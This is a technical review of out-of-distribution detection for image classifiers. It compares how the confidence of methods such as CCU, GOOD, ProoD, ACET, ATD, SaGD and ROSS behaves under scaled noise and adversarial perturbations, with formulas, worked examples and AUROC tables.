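∫ (x − c)² dc, from 0 to x, which equals x³/3

The extra power of x arises because the number of active units grows with x. A mirrored set of units covers negative values. For an image, the method averages over the pixels, so the added variance is s²/3 times the mean of |x_i|³, where s² is a constant the user tunes. Multiplying the image by α multiplies this variance by α³.

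The method doesn't need to compute infinitely many units. It calculates the single variance above and adds independent Gaussian noise with that variance to each logit. It works on a network that already has a Gaussian over its weights and leaves the mean of each logit unchanged. The confidence provably tends to exactly 1/K for any number of classes K and any input other than the origin. The proof uses two approximations, a linear expansion of the network in its weights and a multi-class version of the formula above.

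The table adds a variance of 0.05α³ to the worked example.

| α | Logit gap | Confidence, plain network (%) | Confidence, variance 0.25α² (%) | Confidence, variance 0.25α² + 0.05α³ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 73.1 | 63.1 | 60.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 95.3 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| 20 | 7 | 99.9 | 75.1 | 62.2 |
| 200 | 79 | 100.0 | 77.9 | 54.9 |
| 2,000 | 799 | 100.0 | 78.2 | 51.6 |

In the last column, confidence rises at first because the gap grows faster than the noise, and then falls slowly. The argument of the logistic function shrinks as 1/√α, so α must increase a hundredfold to cut it to a tenth. A larger s² would start the decline earlier.

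The paper's scaling plot shows the same contrast on trained networks. It gives the average confidence on 1,000 test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100 as the images are multiplied by a growing α. With last-layer Laplace alone, the confidence never reached 1/K. It came close on some datasets but stayed far above the ideal 10% on MNIST. With the extension, it converged to 1/K at a small α, and the confidence at α = 1 changed little.

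Another test scaled uniform noise by α = 2,000 and used a Laplace method that covers all layers. The extension lowered this method's MMC from 64.5% to 29.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% for SVHN. The predictions averaged only ten draws, and ten random votes among ten classes give the most popular class an average share of 27.5%. A completely undecided model would therefore produce the SVHN figure, not 10%, under this way of measuring.

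The theorem does not help much inside the image space, because if all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the added variance is at most s²/3 for any image. To improve uncertainty near the data, Kristiadi and colleagues applied the same construction to the hidden-layer values, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the training data than it does in pixels. They tuned the constants s² either for the best fit to held-out real images alone or for both that fit and low confidence on smoothed noise. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR at 95% TPR over five unattacked OOD datasets was 29.8% for last-layer Laplace, 29.6% with the first tuning method and 24.2% with the second. But the second also raised the calibration error on real images from 3.6% to 12.5%. They expected this kind of conflict, because one constant per layer cannot give outliers a high variance and nearby real images a low one.

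### Densities for familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained confidence near 1/K far away without a distribution over the weights. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), estimates two probability densities over the inputs. One, p_in(x), describes the training data. The other, p_out(x), describes a large collection of unrelated images, for which they used the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. With equal prior weight on both, as in their experiments, the probability of class k is

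p_k(x) = ( q_k(x) · p_in(x) + (1/K) · p_out(x) ) / ( p_in(x) + p_out(x) )

where q_k(x) is the softmax output of an ordinary network. Where p_in dominates, the network's answer passes through almost unchanged. Where p_out dominates, every class gets nearly 1/K, even if the network is certain. The predicted label is always the network's own.

The ratio r = p_in(x)/p_out(x) limits the confidence to at most (r + 1/K)/(r + 1), which is reached when the network gives 100% to one class. With ten classes (K = 10), this maximum is 99.1% at r = 100, 55% at r = 1 and 10.9% at r = 0.01. To control r far from the training data, Meinke and Hein built each density from 100 Gaussians and required every Gaussian in p_out to be wider than every one in p_in. The narrower Gaussians shrink faster as the input moves away, so r falls toward zero.

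In one dimension, let p_in be a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and p_out a Gaussian with standard deviation 2, both centred on 0. Then r = 2 · exp(−0.375x²). With ten classes and a network that is always certain, the confidence is 62.1% at x = 1, 37.8% at x = 2, 15.8% at x = 3 and 10.4% at x = 4. The amount by which confidence exceeds 10% shrinks exponentially in the square of the distance, much faster than with the α³ variance.

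The theorem specifies a distance from the nearest training point beyond which every class probability is at most (1 + ε)/K. As printed, one term of this distance appears to lack a factor of √2. In the example, with a training point at 0 and ε = 0.1, the printed formula gives a distance of 2.63, where the confidence can still be 21.7%. The confidence falls to 11% at a distance of 3.72. The limit itself is not in doubt. Its advantage over limits along a ray is that it depends only on the distance to the data, so it also holds for an input that an attacker has tuned, as long as the tuned input is far enough away.

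Meinke and Hein also bounded the confidence over a whole ball of radius R around an input. They assumed that the input could move R closer to every bump of p_in and, at the same time, R farther from every bump of p_out. In the example, the bound around x = 4 with R = 0.5 is 14.7%, while the true maximum is 11.8%. For 200 uniform noise images per dataset, they computed the largest ball on which the bound is 1.1/K, or 11% with ten classes. They then ran a PGD attack within those balls, with 500 steps and 50 restarts. On all five datasets, the attack on plain networks always found a point with higher confidence than the median real image. It never did against CCU, as the bound guarantees.

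With CCU, test error rose by at most 0.2 percentage points on four of the datasets, but from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. The paper's conclusion that CCU does not reduce test accuracy is therefore nearly true on those four datasets but not on CIFAR-100.

### What the density bound says near the data

Meinke and Hein measured the radius R after rescaling pixel space by the covariance of the training images, so a change counts for more in directions where those images vary less. They kept the covariance's smallest eigenvalue at no less than one millionth of its largest, so one unit of pixel distance can count up to 1,000 times as much in one direction as in another.

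Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined CCU's guarantee against an attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε. The allowed changes form a cube, and the certified ball must contain all of it. In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.01, the cube's corners are a straight-line distance of 0.55 from its centre, and the rescaling can stretch this further. The ball becomes so large that the bound is useless. Even for uniform noise, the bound exceeded the highest confidence on any real test image. Bitterwolf et al. stress that, for noise, this comes from the mismatch between the per-pixel limit and straight-line distance, and CCU did withstand their attacks on uniform noise.

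Near the training data, CCU leaves the network's confidence mostly unchanged. CIFAR-100 photographs, for example, resemble CIFAR-10 photographs too closely for CCU's broad density estimates to tell them apart. CCU trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 93.0 against CIFAR-100 without an attack, and 23.3 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.01.

### Interval bounds around valid images

Bitterwolf and colleagues proposed a training method for this region, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD). It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each unit's value with a lower and an upper limit. At the input, these limits are the lowest and highest pixel values that the attacker can reach. For each later unit, the upper limit combines the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights, and the lower limit does the reverse.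 ReLU is then applied to both limits.

Suppose two pixels have the values 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. One hidden unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and another computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9. If the logit gap between the first and second classes is the first unit minus the second, interval propagation bounds it at 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, so a two-class classifier has at most 64.6% confidence in the first class under any of the allowed changes. The true maximum is 59.9%, because the gap simplifies to x₁ − 2x₂, which cannot exceed 0.4. Interval propagation treats the two units as if they could take their extreme values independently, so it can overstate the maximum confidence but never understate it.

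With K classes, let U_kl be the upper limit for the logit of class k minus that of class l. The confidence anywhere in the cube is at most the largest value, over the classes k, of

1 / (exp(−U_k1) + … + exp(−U_kK))

In an ordinary network the intervals widen so much from layer to layer that the bound is close to 100%. GOOD therefore trains the network to make the bound small. To the usual loss on labelled images, it adds a term that penalises the largest U_kl around each image from 80 Million Tiny Images. The researchers raised ε and the weight of this term gradually, because the intervals are so wide at first that the network would otherwise end up giving the same uncertain answer for every input.

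The guaranteed AUROC compares the ordinary confidence of real images with the upper bounds for OOD inputs. The AUROC under the best possible attack cannot be lower than this. An actual attack gives an upper limit, since a better attack could only reduce the AUROC further. The researchers attacked 1,000 images from each OOD dataset with 500 steps and five restarts, and clipped the results to the image space throughout. The bounds also cover only the valid images within the cube.

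| Trained on | Change allowed per pixel | OOD images | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | Uniform noise | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.0 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
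| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Uniform noise | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

The SVHN figures are close to perfect, and the guaranteed AUROC was between 97.3 and 99.8 on all four OOD datasets tested. For letters against digits, the true worst-case AUROC lies somewhere between the guaranteed 3.3 and the 53.8 measured under attack. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3, which can greatly alter a thin pen stroke.

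On CIFAR-10, the guarantee against CIFAR-100 considerably lowered performance without an attack. GOOD reached an AUROC of 70.0, compared with 84.3 for a plain network of the same design. The researchers had removed the CIFAR images from Tiny Images, but other pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes remained. A network trained to have low confidence around those pictures must also become less confident on real CIFAR-10 images. A variant applies the bound to the 80% of each batch for which it is easiest to satisfy, and trains for low confidence on the remaining images but not around them. It reached an AUROC of 85.6 without an attack and a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3.

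Bounds are useful here partly because an attack on noise can fail even when the detector is not robust. In many GOOD networks for MNIST, all units of some layer are inactive across a region around an OOD input. The output is constant there, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot make progress. The researchers had to start attacks from images with increased contrast and from points that had fooled other models, and still warned that they might have overestimated the robustness of some methods. Their results for adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) show this uncertainty. ACET, proposed by Hein and colleagues, trains for low confidence on the worst input that an attack finds near each OOD training image. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, its attacked AUROC was 74.5, higher than GOOD's, but its guaranteed AUROC was 0.0. That zero means the intervals were too wide to prove anything,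 not that a successful attack exists.

GOOD has no guarantee for large α. Its classifier is an ordinary ReLU network, so the theorem about distant inputs applies wherever the network's last region has rows of V that differ. The flat regions are a possible exception, because all rows of V are zero there and the confidence stays constant once a ray enters its last region. The theorem may therefore not apply to networks trained with GOOD in some directions, but the training uses only valid images and does not ensure this.

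### A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), by Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, combines ideas from both CCU and GOOD. The method, ProoD, keeps an ordinary classifier and adds a small separate network, the discriminator, that estimates the probability D(x) that an input belongs to the training distribution. The probability of class k is

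p_k(x) = D(x) · q_k(x) + (1 − D(x)) / K

The model uses the mixture from CCU, with a discriminator D in place of the densities. The researchers trained D with interval bounds, so they can certify an upper limit for it over a cube around an OOD image. If D is at most 0.2 in that cube and there are K = 10 classes, the confidence is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28%, whatever the classifier outputs. The classifier, a large network, therefore needs no certificate and keeps its accuracy.

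The claim that a small change to the architecture also removes asymptotic overconfidence holds on one condition. The discriminator is itself a two-class ReLU network, so its confidence in one of the two classes approaches 1 as α grows. The change forces all weights in its last layer to be negative. The features entering that layer come from ReLU units and can't be negative, so along a ray each of them eventually grows in proportion to α or stays constant. If at least one keeps growing, the discriminator's logit falls without limit, D tends to 0, and the confidence tends to 1/K. This condition can fail if every unit that responds to the direction of the ray is inactive.

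ProoD makes its discriminator's overconfidence on faraway inputs harmless by fixing in advance which answer the discriminator becomes certain of. D shrinks exponentially as α grows, because the logit falls in proportion to α. Adversarially perturbing a distant input within a small ε does not change the limit, because the attacker can shift the logit only by a bounded amount, as on a plain network.

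The next table compares certified and uncertified methods for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, when an attacker may change each pixel by 0.01. Outlier exposure, a baseline without a certificate, trains a classifier to be unsure on a large set of unrelated images. The first four rows come from Bitterwolf and colleagues, and the last three from the ProoD paper, whose starting classifier was more accurate.

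| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| CCU | 91.6 | 93.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GOOD, bound on 80% of OOD images | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, bound on all OOD images | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 95.6 | 96.1 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| ProoD, discriminator only | – | 67.7 | 62.2 | 61.6 |
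| ProoD | 95.6 | 96.0 | 44.1 | 42.2 |

ProoD matches outlier exposure in accuracy, and its AUROC without an attack is within 0.1 of outlier exposure's, which is what "almost for free" in the paper's title refers to. Its guaranteed AUROC of 42.2 is almost the same as that of the 80% variant of GOOD, whose classifier makes about twice as many errors as ProoD's.

The guaranteed AUROC of 42.2 is still below 50, so an attacker could make the detector worse than guessing, and one attack did, lowering its AUROC to 44.1. The proof rules out only a near-total failure like that of outlier exposure, whose AUROC fell to 7.6. The guarantees were similar for other OOD images, at 47.1 for photographs of classrooms and 55.2 for smooth noise, although ProoD scored at least 99.6 on both without an attack.

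The discriminator alone has a better guarantee, 61.6, but is poor at ordinary detection. Combining the two networks involves a compromise, which the researchers control by adding a constant Δ to the discriminator's logit. The table uses Δ = 3. Suppose that the logit is 1 for a real image and at most −2 around an OOD image. Without the constant, the confidence on the real image cannot exceed 75.8%, and the certified upper limit on confidence around the OOD image is 20.7%. With Δ = 3, these limits rise to 98.4% and 75.8%. The classifier's confidence on real images is then almost unrestricted, but the certificate for the OOD image is much weaker.

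The researchers also attached a discriminator to a classifier with 87.35% accuracy that had been trained to resist adversarial examples on real images. This hardly changed the classifier's AUROC against CIFAR-100 under attack, which went from 75.3 to 75.6, but raised its guaranteed AUROC from 0.0 to 14.3. For this model, the certificate guarantees only a small part of the apparent robustness under attack.

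## Experiments with adversarial noise kept inside the image space

Certificates exist only for some networks and some regions of the input space. Elsewhere, researchers rely on attacks, in which they tune an image within the range of valid pixel values and record how the detector scores it. Hein and colleagues ran this test on noise in the same paper as their theorem about distant inputs. They trained a small convolutional network, LeNet, on MNIST and residual networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained one version of each network normally, one with CEDA and one with ACET, the two remedies they proposed.

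### Two ways to train on noise

Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) adds noise images to the training data and penalises confidence on them. Training minimises

average of −log p_y(x) over labelled images (x, y) + λ · average of max_k log p_k(z) over noise images z

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is the logarithm of the network's confidence on noise. With ten classes, it ranges from −2.30, when every class gets a probability of 10%, to 0, when the network is certain. Minimising it therefore pushes the confidence on noise towards 10%. The researchers set λ to 1, which made half of every batch noise.

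ACET changes only the second term. For each noise image z, PGD first looks for the image u with the highest confidence among those that differ from z by at most ε per pixel, and training then lowers the confidence at u:

λ · average over z of the maximum, over u with |u_i − z_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i, of max_k log p_k(u)

Suppose a network has 30% confidence on a noise image and 99% on the highest-confidence image within the allowed perturbation. CEDA adjusts the weights to lower the 30%, while ACET adjusts them to lower the 99%. ACET takes about as much compute as standard adversarial training, because its search took 40 gradient steps per batch, a fifth as many as the test attack.

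Neither method reduced accuracy much. On CIFAR-10 the test error was 8.87% for both the plain network and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET. On the other three datasets, ACET's test error was within 0.3 percentage points of the plain network's.

### Low confidence on a noise image and next to it

The table gives the AUROC of confidence for telling real test images from noise.

| Trained on | Untuned noise: plain | CEDA | ACET | Tuned noise: plain | CEDA | ACET |
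|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 3.1 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | 94.3 | 100 | 100 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.7 | 100 | 100 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 99.8 |

A network can have low confidence on random noise and high confidence on images close to that noise. On CIFAR-10, CEDA had an MMC of 10.0% on untuned noise, the lowest possible value. But PGD found images within 0.3 per pixel of the same kind of noise with an MMC of 98.5%, and the AUROC was slightly worse than for the plain network.

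The reason is the number of pixels. Suppose the gap between two logits is linear around some noise image, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and mixed signs, and is 0 at the image itself. If every pixel moves by 0.3 in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel and the gap typically changes by 0.3 × 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.17, which gives a confidence of 54%. If an attacker matches each direction to the sign of the weight, the gap changes by 0.3 × 0.01 × 3,072 = 9.2, and the confidence is 99.99%. For uniform noise, clipping to valid pixel values removes about 15% of this change, which still leaves a confidence of 99.96%. Random sampling almost never produces the aligned direction, so a training method that only samples noise gets little information about it. Hein and colleagues likewise warned that CEDA might need too many samples to cover the whole noise distribution.

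CEDA still detected tuned noise on MNIST, with an AUROC of 99.8. This may be real robustness, or PGD may have lacked a gradient to follow, as it did on many GOOD networks for MNIST.

The ACET test generated noise the same way as training did, with the same radius and search method. The AUROC of 99.9 is therefore good evidence that the network resists a longer run of the attack it was trained on, but weaker evidence that it resists attacks that start from other images or use other methods.

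Nguyen and colleagues had already shown with their "fooling images" that undefended networks can classify noise with high confidence. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) attacked an undefended network and networks that Mądry's group had trained to withstand small changes to real images. They started from Gaussian noise, took 100 steps of gradient ascent to raise the probability of a chosen class, and clipped the result to valid pixel values. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they produced an image for each of the ten classes that the networks, including the defended ones, classified with 100% confidence. A few of the images for one defended MNIST network almost looked like digits.

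Galloway and colleagues argued that when a robust model faces such an attack, either its confidence should stay low or the noise should come to resemble the class. The defended networks mostly met neither condition, which is unsurprising because their training covered only points near real images. ACET applies the same kind of training to points near noise.

### What noise training does not improve

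On ordinary photographs, ACET's gains depended on how much the photographs resembled the training data. The figures below are for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested without an attack.

| OOD images | AUROC, plain | AUROC, CEDA | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet, without classes similar to CIFAR-10 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

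For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, noise training changed almost nothing except the results on house numbers. The networks trained on SVHN improved on every set of photographs, with ACET raising the score on classrooms from 94.5 to 99.7. Hein and colleagues attribute the difference to image structure, which CIFAR-10 shares with other photographs but not with noise or house numbers.

Somewhat unexpectedly, ACET also lowered the confidence on real test images attacked with a radius of 0.1 (0.3 for MNIST), although it had never trained on such images. The AUROC for telling clean images from attacked ones rose from 0.4 to 77.8 on SVHN and from 3.4 to 51.2 on CIFAR-10, which is still about chance level.

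Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich developed at the same time, is similar to CEDA but uses a large collection of existing images instead of noise. It works much better than CEDA on photographs. But like CEDA, it trains only on the sampled images, not on the points around them, and its AUROC collapsed under attack in the ProoD comparison.

An obvious next step is to combine real outlier images with ACET's search. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) did so in a method called ALOE, after showing that a wide range of detectors failed when an attacker changed either the real images or the OOD images. ALOE trains on the worst image near each real image, with its correct label, and on the worst image near each outlier, with a uniform label that assigns 1/K to every class. The loss for an outlier is then

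−(1/K) · (log p_1(u) + … + log p_K(u))

Like the noise term in ACET, the ALOE loss is lowest when all classes are equally likely. With ten classes, its minimum is 2.30. It penalizes high confidence far more than the ACET term does. If one class has a probability of 99.9% and the other nine share the rest equally, the ALOE loss is 8.2, which is 5.9 above its minimum, and it grows without limit as the confidence approaches 100%. The ACET term can never exceed its minimum by more than 2.3.

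### What a robust detector should do with an attacked photograph

Since 2020, most attacks on OOD detectors have started from photographs rather than noise, and studies disagree about how a detector should treat the altered photographs. Suppose each pixel in a photograph of a cat is changed by an invisible amount, and the classifier now labels it "dog". Lorenz and colleagues, and Gursoy and Mansard (2026) in *TriScore*, want the detector to flag the picture because the label is wrong. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, want the detector to accept it because it still shows a cat, and they regard flagging it as a false alarm.

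Rejecting attacked photographs can therefore count as a success or a failure. Lorenz's group used PGD, with changes of up to 4/255, to attack a residual network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They then had 16 detectors separate clean photographs from attacked ones. Twelve detectors had an AUROC of about 5 or less, including confidence, at 4.1. Two detectors based on Mahalanobis distance, a feature distance that takes the spread of the features into account, reached 99.95 and 95.2. By the standard of Li and colleagues, the better of these two would be almost useless, because it rejects nearly every photograph that has been invisibly changed.

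The results also depend heavily on the attack. Against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, the better Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 49.2. Confidence showed the reverse pattern on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 86.9 against DeepFool and 43.6 against PGD. PGD continues well beyond the decision boundary, but DeepFool stops close to it, where two classes are almost equally likely and confidence is low, so its images can be easy to detect even though it is very good at changing labels.

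Gursoy and Mansard used a similar set-up and averaged their results over ten attacks and four ImageNet classifiers. Their detector, TriScore, combines a version of the energy score, the sensitivity of the prediction to changes in the features, and the stability of the class probabilities when the image is flipped or cropped. On attacked photographs, TriScore had a mean AUROC of 65.8, compared with 59.9 for confidence. On ordinary OOD photographs, TriScore scored 82.7 and confidence 82.3. All ten attacks targeted the classifier. They also attacked TriScore directly and state that it does not withstand this.

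*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports a similar limit. Its detector scores an image by whether the prediction stays the same under six mild changes, such as a small rotation. At a radius of 2/255, this score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 83, compared with 37 for softmax confidence. Attacks that also penalised unstable predictions could evade the detector, but they changed the label much less often.

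### Attacks on both kinds of image

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) re-examined existing defences. They criticised earlier papers for attacking the classifier and then measuring the detector, for using very small radii, such as 1/255 on CIFAR-10, or for leaving the real images unperturbed. They ran PGD directly on each detector's score with radii of up to 8/255, attacking only the real images, only the OOD images, or both. At 8/255, almost all earlier methods did worse than guessing.

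Their own method, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), extracts features with the body of a classifier that already resists attacks on real images. It trains a small network to distinguish the features of real images from those of outlier images and from features that a generator produces to fool it. Training applies PGD attacks to the real images and the outliers. In a two-dimensional example, training with attacks on real points alone pushed the decision boundary away from them, while training with attacks on outliers alone moved it closer, which can make the real points easier to misclassify. Robustness to attacks on real images thus partly conflicts with robustness to attacks on outliers, and an evaluation that uses only one kind of attack can miss a loss of robustness to the other.

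Li and colleagues attacked both in-distribution and OOD images with five standard attacks from a public toolbox, at a radius of 8/255 and with 10 steps. Their method, SaGD, trains on attacked images and scores an input by its feature distance to nearby training images. Averaged over six OOD datasets, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 95.8 without an attack and 94.7 under PGD, while ATD's fell from 94.2 to 79.6. They also found that CCU and ACET were not resilient, with an average FPR at 95% TPR above 60% on CIFAR-10 and above 80% on CIFAR-100. ACET's near-perfect results on tuned noise therefore did not carry over to attacked photographs.

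The toolbox attacks may not have tested SaGD very hard. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, its AUROC rose from 87.3 to 88.1 under PGD. An attacker who optimises the detection score can always leave an image unchanged, so a reasonably good search should not make detection easier. Under another of the attacks, FAB, ATD's AUROC and FPR on CIFAR-100 were identical to the clean values to two decimal places, which suggests that the attack had no effect on that detector. These attacks aim to change a classifier's label, whereas SaGD's score is a distance between features. The 94.7 is therefore a result for attacks that were not adapted to the detector.

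### Smoothing the score

Smoothing defences average out the effect of an attack and need no retraining. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose one called ROSS, which can use any existing detection score. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the image 25 times, computes the score for each noisy copy, and takes the median, so a few extreme values have little influence. It also measures how much the scores vary, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. Let t be the score that 95% of real images exceed. If the median m is below t, ROSS returns m. Otherwise it returns

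t + (m − t) · (1 + 0.05/MAD)

With t = 0.7 and m = 0.9, the result is 1.4 if the MAD is 0.02 and 1.0 if it is 0.1. The researchers expect real images to have more stable scores than OOD images, and the formula raises the result for stability only where the score is already high. Without that condition, it would also raise the result for OOD images whose scores are stable and low.

Two PGD attacks were tested separately, one that raised the score of OOD images so that the detector would accept them and one that lowered the score of real CIFAR images so that it would reject them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with confidence as the score, raising the score of OOD images reduced the AUROC to 57.8 at a radius of 2/255, 25.1 at 4/255 and 3.8 at 8/255. With ROSS, the AUROC was 52.7 at 8/255. Its best variant used fDBD, a score that estimates how far an image's features lie from the decision boundaries.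 Some defences work against only one of the attacks. PRO, which searches around each image for the lowest score and uses that, had an AUROC of 54.1 with fDBD when the attacker lowered the scores of real images, but 19.6 when the attacker raised those of OOD images. ROSS had about 59 in both cases.

The amount of noise controls a trade-off. These figures are for ROSS with GEN, an entropy-based score, on CIFAR-10, when PGD changes each pixel of the OOD images by up to 8/255 to raise their scores.

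| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 50.5 |

With the most noise, the attack makes little difference, but only because the detector is already close to guessing.

The attack in these tests optimised the base score of a single image, not the smoothed score that ROSS returns. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that averages gradients over noisy copies, at a radius of 4/255. It was weaker, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher than the base-score attack did. They argue that the base score gives a more precise direction at this noise level. The check used ROSS with five copies instead of 25, and an average over so few copies is noisy, so it doesn't show how ROSS would fare against an attacker with more compute.

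A proof cannot fill this gap at these settings. With Gaussian noise, moving an image by a distance r can raise the median score at most to a certain percentile of the scores around the original image. That percentile depends on r divided by the noise's standard deviation. If all 3,072 values change by 2/255, r is 0.43, or 4.3 standard deviations, and the percentile is 99.999. The bound is then roughly the highest score among 100,000 noisy copies of the original image, and it is far weaker at 8/255.

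The next table compares the tests. For TriScore and confidence on ImageNet, the attacked photographs are the OOD inputs, and the AUROC without an attack is computed with ordinary OOD photographs.

| Detector and training data | Images attacked | Radius | Target of the attack | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSS with fDBD, CIFAR-10 | OOD | 8/255 | Score before smoothing | 86.6 | 58.8 |
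| ROSS with fDBD, CIFAR-10 | Real | 8/255 | Score before smoothing | 86.6 | 59.1 |
| ROSS with GEN, CIFAR-100 | OOD | 8/255 | Score before smoothing | 69.8 | 43.9 |
| ATD, CIFAR-10 | Both | 8/255 | Toolbox PGD | 94.2 | 79.6 |
| SaGD, CIFAR-10 | Both | 8/255 | Toolbox PGD | 95.8 | 94.7 |
| SaGD, CIFAR-100 | Both | 8/255 | Toolbox PGD | 87.3 | 88.1 |
| Confidence, ImageNet | Real | 4/255 | Classifier, ten attacks | 82.3 | 59.9 |
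| TriScore, ImageNet | Real | 4/255 | Classifier, ten attacks | 82.7 | 65.8 |

The highest scores under attack come from attacks that did not target the detector's own score. The table therefore does not rank the defences, and comparing SaGD's 94.7 with ROSS's 58.8 gives little indication of which would do better against the same adaptive attacker.

### What valid-image attacks can settle

If PGD finds a valid noise image that the network classifies with 100% confidence, someone could save that image to a file and submit it, and the detector would accept it. The AUROC of 3.5 for the plain CIFAR-10 network is therefore firm evidence that the detector fails on such images. A failed attack does not prove that no such image exists, so ACET's 99.9 and the results for the defences in the table are less certain.

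Even a perfect search inside the image space cannot show how a classifier behaves outside it. For example, we can give any ReLU classifier an extra hidden unit that computes max(0, x₁ − 1) from the first pixel value x₁, and add ten times its output to the logit of class 1. On every valid image, x₁ is at most 1, so the unit outputs 0, and all confidences and results of attacks inside the image space stay the same. If scaled noise has x₁ = 11.2, the unit outputs 10.2 and raises the logit of class 1 by 102, which makes the classifier practically certain of class 1 unless another logit was already ahead by about that much or more.

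On CIFAR-10, the network trained with ACET had a mean maximum confidence of only 11.2% on noise tuned to raise its confidence. The same network still reached 99.9% confidence on uniform noise when the noise was multiplied by a large enough factor.

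## Experiments with noise scaled out of the image space

ACET made it hard for an attacker to raise a network's confidence on valid noise images. Hein and colleagues also measured how far outside the image space the same networks become nearly certain. They drew 10,000 images of uniform noise and searched, for each one, for the smallest scaling factor α ≥ 1 at which the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The search only scaled the noise and did not otherwise optimize it.

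### The smallest α that gives 99.9% confidence

The table gives the median of the smallest α over the 10,000 images. Hein's group then clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence. The rows on saturated values follow from the median α, because a uniform value multiplied by α exceeds 1 with probability 1 − 1/α.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
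|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median α, plain network | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median α, ACET | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Above 95% confidence after clipping, plain (%) | 98.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Above 95% confidence after clipping, ACET (%) | 0.0 | 50.2 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Values that clipping sets to 1, plain (%) | 33 | 96 | 88 | 90 |
| Values that clipping sets to 1, ACET (%) | 100 | 98 | 98 | 90 |

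These distances are large for the colour datasets. A uniform noise image with 3,072 values lies about 32 from the origin, so α = 8.1 moves it by 227, about four times the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. On MNIST, α = 1.5 moves the noise by only 8, and two thirds of the pixel values stay within the valid range. The plain MNIST network therefore becomes nearly certain almost as soon as the noise leaves the image space.

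ACET raised the median α about sixfold on CIFAR-10 and less than twofold on SVHN. It did not raise the median on CIFAR-100, although the ACET network for that dataset had an AUROC of 99.8 on tuned noise inside the image space. Hein and colleagues concluded that even training aimed at this kind of overconfidence can't prevent it far from the data.

The MNIST figure for ACET is hard to interpret. Neural-network software usually stores numbers to about seven significant digits, so at α = 3 × 10¹⁵ the sums inside the network can be so large that rounding errors alone exceed the logit gap needed for 99.9% confidence. The median shows that this network stays below 99.9% confidence over an enormous range of α, but its exact value may be a result of rounding.

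### What the clipped images test

Clipping turns most of the colour images nearly white, so the share above 95% measures confidence on images that are valid but look nothing like ordinary noise. The plain MNIST network is an exception, because only a third of the pixels turn white at α = 1.5.

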